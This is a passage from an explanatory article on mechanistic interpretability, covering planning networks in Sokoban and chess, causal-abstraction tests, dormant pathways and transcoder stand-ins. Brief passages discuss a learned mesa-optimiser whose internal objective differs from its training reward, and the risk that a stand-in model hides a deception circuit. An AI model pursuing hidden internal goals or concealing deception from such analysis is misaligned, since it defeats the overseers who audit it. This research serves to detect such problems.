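The researchers describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering. The 21 unlabelled channels are more than a fifth of the total, although they seem to matter little to performance. Some of the labels also fit loosely. The researchers used a linear formula to predict each channel's values from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves. The average correlation was 66% for the box-movement channels, 48% for the 29 combined-plan channels and 40% for the unlabelled ones, so the combined-plan labels fit only a little better than no label. These figures are lower bounds, since a linear formula can't capture the routes that the network evaluates and discards.

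The account also simplifies the network's memory. Each layer stores two sets of numbers, and the researchers focused on the first because the second usually looked similar and mattered less. But replacing the second set with its average at the start of every move reduced performance by about 21%, so the account leaves out something the network uses.

Some of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box partway, switches to another and then returns to the first, which saves steps. The account doesn't cover how the agent decides when to switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the plan it chooses, for no apparent reason.

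Sokoban may be an unusually favourable case, because the network's channels match the layout of the board and the same kernel works on every square. Language models have no comparable spatial layout. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, gives the Sokoban network's size as 1.28 million weights, about a hundredth of the 124 million in GPT-2 small, which is itself tiny by current standards.

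### What a record of moves would miss

The network usually takes short routes because its trails grow one square at a time. A shorter route usually connects first, and the competition then suppresses the others. The numbers in the path channels don't measure a route's length. But the network loses 0.1 points for every move, so somebody fitting a surrogate to its behaviour might conclude that it estimates the length of each route and picks the shortest.

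In ordinary levels, both explanations predict much the same moves. To tell them apart, Taufeeque and colleagues used a level with a short and a long route and wrote an unfinished trail for each into the network's memory. Both trails stopped two squares from the target, so the shorter route's trail would no longer get there first. The network took the longer route, whose trail had higher numbers when it reached the target. This intervention would be impossible with black-box access because it requires changing the network's memory without changing the board.

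Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. Its internal measure of a route differs from the training reward. The difference is harmless here, but it would be hard to detect from the agent's moves alone, because the agent nearly always takes the shorter route.

The agent also wastes moves by walking in circles, often near the start of a level. The 2024 study found that the plan read by the probes changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, which suggests that the agent uses them to gain time for planning. A network trained with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving replaced some of the circling with waiting, and the total time spent circling or waiting stayed the same.

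Circling also limits how closely an ordinary surrogate can match the agent. When the agent returns to where it started, the board is the same as before, but the agent must eventually make a different move or it would circle forever. A decision tree that takes only the board as input must output the same move every time, so without some record of the past, its fidelity can't reach 100% on episodes with such circles, however large the tree is.

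### Mazes, chess and larger agents

The Sokoban work grew out of a smaller study from February 2023, *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*. The network in that study solves loop-free mazes by marking dead ends and working back from them. If every branch beyond a junction is a dead end, the network marks the junction too, and it continues until only the route between the two goals is unmarked. The maze-solving mouse from the same year was harder to study, and Mini and colleagues didn't explain how it calculates a path.

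In 2024 Jenner and colleagues found evidence of planning in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program. They studied the network alone, using puzzles with one clearly best line of play. Choosing a good first move may require a player to work out their second move, after the opponent's reply. Disturbing the activations on the second move's destination square had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. So did cutting a single connection that carries information from that square to the first move's destination. A probe could also predict the second move from the activations. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended this analysis to longer lines and alternative moves.

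However, finding such a mechanism isn't enough to predict what the network will do. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move each of the network's 15 layers would favour if the calculation stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, including simple checkmates, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the network's final output was a different move. The look-ahead mechanism was working in these puzzles too, though its effects in the same three tests were somewhat smaller.

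The later layers seem to override it with a preference for safe play. Of the 8,648 puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, 87% required a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. When they altered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of these puzzles. The same change raised the solve rate on a general set of puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.4%, though the network also failed some puzzles it had solved before. The researchers don't know how the network implements this preference. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead mechanism would have expected the network to play the winning move. The Sokoban account is less prone to this kind of error because it traces the plan through to the next action.

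Recent work on larger agents has mostly read plans from activations, as Bush and colleagues did, rather than tracing them through the weights. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a decoder to predict a language-model agent's next several actions from its activations before and after it reasons in words. The decoder predicts all the actions at once, because one that could build on its own earlier predictions might do some of the planning itself.

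AI systems can now do part of this research. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms internal plans. Du and Chung had divided the work of Bush and colleagues into 11 findings, and the agents recovered 8.33 of them on average. The agents had no internet access, but they may have remembered some of the findings, since the original paper came out in 2025 and could have been in their training data. They were good at finding activations that predicted future moves but weaker at using them to change the network's behaviour, and they never discovered that the network plans from both ends.

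## How a mechanistic account is tested, and whether it is unique

The researchers tested their account of the Sokoban network by erasing parts of its memory and overwriting its planned moves. Most evidence for mechanistic accounts comes from interventions like these. Such interventions can refute a wrong account, but several conflicting accounts may pass the same tests.

### Removing a part or swapping it

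The simplest test is ablation. Researchers remove a component, or replace its output with zero or an average value, and check whether the behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the task probably doesn't depend on that component, although other parts of the network sometimes compensate for the missing one. If performance drops, the component matters, but the drop alone doesn't show what the component does.

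Activation patching, which He and colleagues used to measure circuit size, is a more specific test that copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If patching one component's activation from the first run into the second changes the answer to "Paris", that component probably helps the model recall where a landmark is.

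An *interchange intervention* uses the same kind of swap to test a specific algorithm. The account has to name the algorithm's intermediate variables and say which part of the network holds each one. The experimenter picks two inputs, a base and a source. They run the algorithm on the base but give one variable the value it would have on the source, then make the matching swap in the network. If the account is right, the two outputs agree. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of base-source pairs for which they do:

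$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{b,s} \mathbb{1}\left[A_{b \leftarrow s} = N_{b \leftarrow s}\right]$

Here n is the number of possible inputs, and A and N are the outputs of the algorithm and the network on base b after a swap from source s. Each pair (b, s) counts as 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. When there are too many pairs to try, researchers use a random sample.

This score is based on *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a correct but simplified description of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network.

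### One network, two algorithms

The XOR function takes two on-off inputs, a and b, and its output is on when exactly one of them is on. One way to compute it is (a or b) and not (a and b). Another is (a and not b) or (b and not a). The first has "a or b" and "a and b" as its intermediate variables, and the second has "a and not b" and "b and not a".

A network has two inputs, a and b, and five hidden on-off units. In the first layer, P is on when only a is on, Q when only b is on, and R when both are. In the second layer, U is on when any of P, Q and R is on, and V is on when R is on while P and Q are off. The output is on when U is on and V is off.

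| a, b | P | Q | R | U | V | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To test the first algorithm, we match "a or b" with U and "a and b" with V, since the table shows that each pair always agrees. With (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping "a and b" in the algorithm changes it from 1 to 0, so the output becomes 1. The same swap in the network changes V from 1 to 0 while U stays on, so the output also becomes 1. Every other swap matches too, because the output unit computes "U and not V", which is how the algorithm combines the matching variables.

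To test the second algorithm, we match "a and not b" with P and "b and not a" with Q. With the same base and source, swapping the first variable changes the algorithm's output to 1. In the network, P switches on, which switches V off, and the output becomes 1. Whenever P or Q is on, U is on and V is off, so the output is on. When both P and Q are off, U and V copy R, and the output is off. The output is always "P or Q", so the second algorithm also has an IIA of 100%.

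The test can still reject a bad account. If we match "a or b" with P instead of U, the outputs agree for only 10 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 62.5%. Since a bad account can score this high, a middling IIA is weak evidence that an account is correct.

Arguably, both algorithms are right, because the network carries out one in its first layer and recodes the result in its second. They conflict only if each is supposed to be the network's only algorithm. The evidence from ablation is mixed. If we remove V, the network gets (1, 1) wrong, so V looks essential. But if we also remove R, the network is right on every input again, and the second algorithm still describes it while the first doesn't.

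### Counting the explanations of a trained network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations of a trained network with two hidden layers of three units each. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit that assigned every unit a logic gate consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

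They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for units that could hold their variables. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

A circuit can have so many readings because activations are continuous, and the analyst must choose the cutoff between "off" and "on". In another XOR network from the study, one unit computes "not both inputs" if the cutoff is −0.003 and "neither input" if it is 0.321. Such choices multiply across units, and the circuit containing this unit has 24 readings.

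Some of these explanations differ less than one would expect from the counts. In that second network, four of 56 candidate formulas passed the interchange test, but all four build XOR from "a or b" and "a and b". Two of them are the same formula with the negations in different places. The explanations disagree more seriously about location, because two different units could each hold "a or b".

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations up to four gates, with no clear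 change after that.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had too many circuits to list, so they searched only its last few layers, which have three units each, and found 3,209 circuits that perfectly reproduced the network's output on the training images. Each of these still works when attached to the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many such circuits.

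### Does it matter that explanations aren't unique?

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not affect large language models. But they think anyone who believes this needs to show why it would go away. In their experiments, adding units increased the number of explanations and adding tasks reduced it. Large models have many of both, so the results don't show which effect would be larger.

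Stricter criteria might also rule out some of the rivals. IIA checks only the parts that an account names, whereas full causal abstraction requires the account to cover the other parts or justify leaving them out. Someone who proposes the first algorithm for the hand-built XOR network would then have to explain what P, Q and R do. Choosing the smallest circuit is a poor substitute, because it didn't single out one explanation in these experiments and it is hard to see why one extra unit should disqualify an entirely different account.

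Méloux and colleagues also recommend combining several kinds of evidence, an approach that Martina Vilas and colleagues have adapted from cognitive neuroscience. This helps with the XOR network, where both algorithms pass the interchange test but only one survives the removal of R and V. The field has not yet agreed on a set of tests. Barez and colleagues describe its standards as still evolving, with recent calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims.

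Researchers can also make claims that don't require a unique explanation. For example, the certified claims about circuit size are only that some set of heads works, so a second set that works equally well doesn't contradict them.

### Dormant pathways

In larger networks, information is usually spread over many units, so researchers often patch a *direction*, a weighted combination of activations, rather than whole units. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one automatically by adjusting the direction until swapping it changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned that patching such a direction can produce the predicted output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

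The toy example is a network with three hidden units that copies a number x to its output. The first unit holds x but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but a nonzero value would count double in the output. The third also holds x and passes it to the output. When x is 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and when x is 5, they are (5, 0, 5).

We can now patch the direction that combines the first two units equally, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. The patch raises their sum from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction carried x. But the difference in the sum came from the first unit, which has no effect on the output, and the patch changed the output by activating the second unit, which is otherwise always 0. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway.

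They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task, in which the model has to choose Mary rather than John. One test is to remove the part of the direction that does not affect the next calculation and see whether the patch still works. They ran this test on a direction in one feed-forward layer and on a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The middle column below shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the preference disappeared.

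| What they patched | Preference reduced by | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Swapping the activation along the direction in the feed-forward layer has far more effect than swapping the whole layer's activation, and most of that effect depends on a component that doesn't affect the model's output on its own. The direction in the residual stream passes the check. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction in the feed-forward layer after replacing its weights with random numbers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, they found directions that changed which fact the model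 recalled, in layers where swapping the whole activation did almost nothing. A small permanent edit to the weights can have the same effect, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and pointed out that a good direction can also fail the check. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries x. Patching this unit changes the output from 1 to 5, but after removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, patching changes the output only to 1.8.

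That figure depends on whether we rescale the remaining direction, which is shorter than the original. If we restore it to full length, the patch gives 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so the check can't distinguish the two. Without rescaling, the check favours the misleading direction, which gives 2.6. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check is unreliable in this example.

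Wu and colleagues' other objections concern the evidence from real models. They regard reversing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, because their own work on another task reached an IIA of about 85%. They also object that the preference measure can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure shows a reduction of about 50%, although the answer stays the same. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that each direction should have been fitted to many pairs and tested on others.

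These are good reasons to doubt that careful researchers would have been fooled in these cases. But they don't explain the result with random weights, because a layer with random weights has learned nothing for a patch to reveal. The two sides are fairly close in practice. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper, and the reply reproduced the main figures for the name task. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, which all the information must pass through, and confirming the direction's role with further tests.

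### When the mapping does the work

DAS normally uses a linear mapping, which rotates the activations before some of them are swapped, but causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if any reversible mapping is allowed, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it, with an IIA of 100%. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still produce every output.

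Roughly, this works because the activations identify the exact input. A complicated enough mapping can act as a lookup table that gives the algorithm's output after the swap and returns activations that produce it. The mapping then does the calculation that was attributed to the network.

They also showed that this can happen in practice. Using flexible mappings, they matched an algorithm for the name task to language models with random weights and reached an IIA of 100%, although an untrained model can't do the task at all. Linear mappings did well only once the model had learned the task. The flexible mappings failed on sentences with names that weren't in their training data, so testing on such sentences would have revealed the problem.

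One answer is to restrict the mappings. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the dispute is about which operations on the network should count as evidence. The paper notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have non-linear representations. If that remains true, linear mappings would miss little in language models.

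But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that linear mappings can also mislead. Suppose one direction in a model separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear mapping can combine the two, so that swapping "gender" changes the verb from "is" to "are". English verbs don't change with gender, so a competent model doesn't need to connect them. The researchers nevertheless found such a mapping in Pythia-1B, a small language model.

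Their second case is harder to spot because the account is plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might compute a "carry the one" variable, since 7 + 4 is more than 9. If so, replacing that variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a mapping that produced such changes, but removing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This suggests that addition barely depends on the two dimensions in the mapping, though the model may be compensating for their loss.

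The mappings in both cases were slightly more flexible than the usual rotations, which couldn't consistently produce these effects. The researchers prove that rotations can also give misleading results, under stricter conditions. They suggest detecting the problem by comparing the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. The two are perpendicular in both misleading cases but line up for genuine subject-verb agreement.

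A high IIA also does not establish where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes agreement under interventions from the stronger requirement that each variable has a separate block of the network.

### Proofs from a mechanistic account

A mechanistic account can also support a proof about the network itself rather than a copy of it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention head, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

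The researchers examined the weights and found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on order left accuracy unchanged.

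A computer can prove a model's accuracy by trying all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A mechanistic account of the model allows shorter proofs. For example, because the order of the numbers hardly matters, one proof requires checking only sequences with at most three different numbers, and uses the results to bound the rest. A proof must use a worst-case bound for anything the account doesn't explain.

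| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the model's parts and check each one | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the account to shorten the checks | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | about 4 million | 67.5% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. With further cuts in computation, the guarantee weakens quickly, and one of the 102 proof strategies guaranteed only 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues trace this weakening to small leftover terms in the weights that look like noise. These terms mostly have little effect in normal use, but unless a proof establishes how they combine, it has to allow for the worst case.

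Such a guarantee covers every input in the stated range, not just those tested. It holds even if the account is mistaken or isn't the only correct one, though a mistaken account leads to a weaker guarantee or a longer proof. This provides a way to compare rival accounts, since the better one should guarantee more accuracy for the same amount of calculation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

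The examples are still small. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have since obtained useful guarantees for networks that do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and related operations. More detailed accounts again gave better guarantees. The main obstacle to extending this work to larger models was that people had written each proof by hand. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates a related task, finding circuits that provably match the network over a whole range of inputs, but it relies on verification software that can't yet handle the most advanced models.

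## Simplified stand-ins for a network's internals

The transformers in those proofs are small enough for researchers to analyse their weights directly. Language models are too large for that, so researchers usually train a second, simpler network to imitate part of the model's internals and study that. Training this network requires white-box access, but the resulting explanation describes a copy and can be wrong about the original in some of the same ways as a decision tree fitted to behaviour.

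### Fitting features to activations

Neurons are often polysemantic, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept over many of them. Researchers call this superposition. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to undo it. Researchers record the activations at one place in the model, and the autoencoder learns to convert them into a much longer list of numbers, called *features*, and back again. Nearly all the features have to be zero at any one time. Training minimises

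$\text{loss} = \lVert \text{target} - \text{prediction} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times \text{penalty for active features}$

where the target is the original set of activations and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list of active features. With so few active at once, many features respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of Texas.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point but not how the model computed them. A *transcoder* is trained with the same kind of loss, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input, so it approximates a step of the calculation. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this makes it simpler to compute how one feature affects another. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to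 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and readable as autoencoders. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two methods on a transformer whose true features are known, and the transcoder did better on every measure in every configuration.

One can test either kind of copy by substituting its prediction into the model and measuring how much the output changes. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) did this with autoencoders and found that substitutions at later layers generally changed the output less. An error introduced at a later layer also has fewer remaining layers in which to grow.

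### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a stand-in for all of a model's feed-forward layers at once. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$

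where $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature activations at layer ℓ′ and the weights $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ turn them into a contribution to layer ℓ. The largest versions had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. On average, 88 and 235 of these features were active per token, and the reconstruction errors were 11.5% and 21.7%.

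The *replacement model* is the original model with the transcoder's predictions in place of the feed-forward layers' outputs and the attention layers unchanged. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with over 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which uses replacement models to study how language-model agents handle memory, reports a 98.7% match on its own set of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The match rate, like a decision tree's fidelity, depends heavily on the test cases.

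Matching the original model on half the tokens is not enough for a reliable account, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy separately for each prompt they study. They fix the attention patterns at the values from the original model's run. At every layer and token, they also add an error term, the difference between the layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction. If the real output is 5.0 and the transcoder predicts 4.2, the error term is 0.8. The result, a *local replacement model*, has the same activations and output as the original, but as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, only for the prompt that supplied the error terms. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

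An *attribution graph* shows how the features, the input tokens and the error terms combine to produce one output token. Each arrow's strength is the activation of its source multiplied by a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming arrows. Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because the copy doesn't model how they arise. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth.

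In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the Texas features. To check the longer route in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

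This is one of Lindsey and colleagues' successes. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the graphs take the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the model's answer, B, to a feature that marks the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depends on attention.

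Error terms are another reason, and two scores measure how much they matter. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines *completeness* as the share of each node's incoming influence that does not come from error terms, averaged over nodes and weighted by importance. The *replacement score* is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels along paths without error terms. The paper's best transcoder scored 0.90 on completeness but only 0.62 on replacement. This gap is unsurprising because the effect of error terms compounds along a path. If a tenth of the influence at every step came from error terms, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence along a five-step path would be free of them. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model.

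### The proxy fidelity problem

Both scores measure how much of the calculation passes through readable features. They can't show whether the original model connects those features in the same way. A stand-in can match every activation and still get the mechanism wrong, as in this example:

- Network: b = 2x, then y = 3b
- Stand-in: b = 2x, and y = 6x

With x = 4, both give b = 8 and y = 24, and they agree for every other x. But if we overwrite b with 10, the network's output changes to 30 while the stand-in's stays at 24. Someone who studied only the stand-in would conclude that b has no effect on y.

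Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. They are most concerned about claims that something is absent. If researchers find no circuit for deception in a stand-in, the network may still have one, because the two can compute the same output in different ways.

Cross-layer transcoders are especially prone to this mistake because an early-layer feature can contribute directly to every later layer, as x does to y in the stand-in. Using one early feature instead of a chain also lowers the penalty for active features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* trained these transcoders on a toy model with a known mechanism and found that they could replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that matched its behaviour. This could easily mislead an examiner who wants to know whether a model works out an answer or recalls it.

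Ameisen and colleagues knew of this risk and accepted it partly because the graphs are easier to read. In one comparison, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the graph from the separate transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features repeatedly reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph left out.

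The researchers also tested the mechanism by making the same change to a feature in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The mismatch grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations more accurately but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these effects and much worse at predicting their size. The researchers suspect the size errors come from holding the model's normalisation constant, which normally rescales activations at each layer.

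Most of the interventions in the case studies are less demanding. The researchers usually change several related features at once, at whichever layers give the largest effect, and check only whether other features and the output move in the expected direction. The way they apply the change guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's output, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

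Barez and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to test the stand-in with interchange interventions, treating it as the proposed algorithm and its features as the variables. Changing b would then expose the faulty stand-in above. The second is to use the same test to guide training, so that the stand-in learns to respond to changes as the network does.

They also suggest proving a theorem that limits how far the internals can differ when the reconstruction is good. Such a theorem would need further assumptions, because the stand-in above reconstructs everything perfectly and still has the wrong mechanism. Until there are better guarantees, Barez and colleagues want researchers to state how much of the network they examined. For example, a researcher might report finding no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than no deception circuit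 at all.

A preliminary note published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes "Jacobian matching", which trains the stand-in to match the network in how sensitive each output is to small changes in the input. In the example, y changes by 3 for each unit of b in the network and by 0 in the stand-in, so Jacobian matching would penalise the difference.

Another approach, used in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), is to break the network's weights themselves into simpler pieces. At the same sparsity, these pieces reproduced the model's behaviour better than transcoders trained to match each layer's output, though some of the advantage may come from training the pieces on the model's final output. The paper also describes a useful way to check a stand-in by running it once with the original model's activations as input to each layer and once with its own activations.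 A perfectly faithful stand-in would do about equally well both times.

Transcoders may also be more similar to the original network than they appear. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features are essentially the network's own neurons.

### Brackets, and a simplification that fails on new ones

The faulty stand-in at least gives the right output for every x, whereas many simplifications match the original only on familiar inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with small transformers that learned to close nested brackets. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket must be "}", because "{" is the most recent bracket still open. The training data had 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep.

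The researchers tested each model on closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening brackets. The models were perfect on familiar structures with different brackets, nearly perfect on structures that had never appeared in training, and about 75% accurate on sequences nested more than ten deep.

Each model had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer computed each position's nesting depth, and the second used these depths to find the matching open bracket. An attention head computes a list of numbers, called a query, for the current position and another, called a key, for each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head takes from that position.

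Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's 32-dimensional keys and queries. They collected these vectors from 1,000 training sequences and kept only the directions along which the vectors varied most. With four dimensions left, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. On new structures, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handled new structures. Sorting the keys and queries into clusters and replacing each with the centre of its cluster had a similar effect.

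The discarded dimensions apparently held fine distinctions that matter only in harder cases. The simplified keys and queries still showed whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which is often enough to find the right partner in familiar sequences. Even an eight-dimensional version failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original closed correctly.

A different simplification would instead lead a researcher to overestimate how well the original model handles deep nesting. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer take all its information from the position with the best-matching key, rather than spreading its attention over several positions. This *one-hot attention* doesn't depend on any sample of data. It closely matched the original on both familiar and new structures, but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. The original sometimes gives the most attention to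 the right bracket but still gets the answer wrong because it also attends to others. The simplified model can't make that mistake because it attends to only one position.

The researchers then trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

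The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement on the characters in these names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to be an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. Agreement on spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text, fell less.

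These models are tiny, and fitting the simplification to more varied data might close some of the gap. But the weakness also appears in stand-ins for much larger models. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The error terms made this failure visible, but the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a transcoder may also rely on shortcuts or memorised patterns that seem clear and accurate until the data change.

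### Explaining a closed model through an open one

Most people have only black-box access to commercial language models, so researchers often study an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and hope that the findings carry over. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. In their main test, each model read a passage and judged whether a statement was true. The researchers recorded

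$\ell = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false})$

which some providers reveal through the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured the change in ℓ. If two models both start at 3, and deleting a sentence lowers one to 1 and leaves the other at 3, they agree on the answer but only the first depends on that sentence.

The table gives the median agreement between pairs of models as r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a linear function of the other's numbers explains. The rows on internals cover only open models, except the last, which also includes closed models as targets.

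| What the researchers compared | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Answers (ℓ) | 0.718 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effect of deleting a word | 0.168 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change after a deletion | 0.843 |
| How far that change points towards "true" or "false" | 0.201 |
| Attention in one model, effect of deletion in another | 0.002 |

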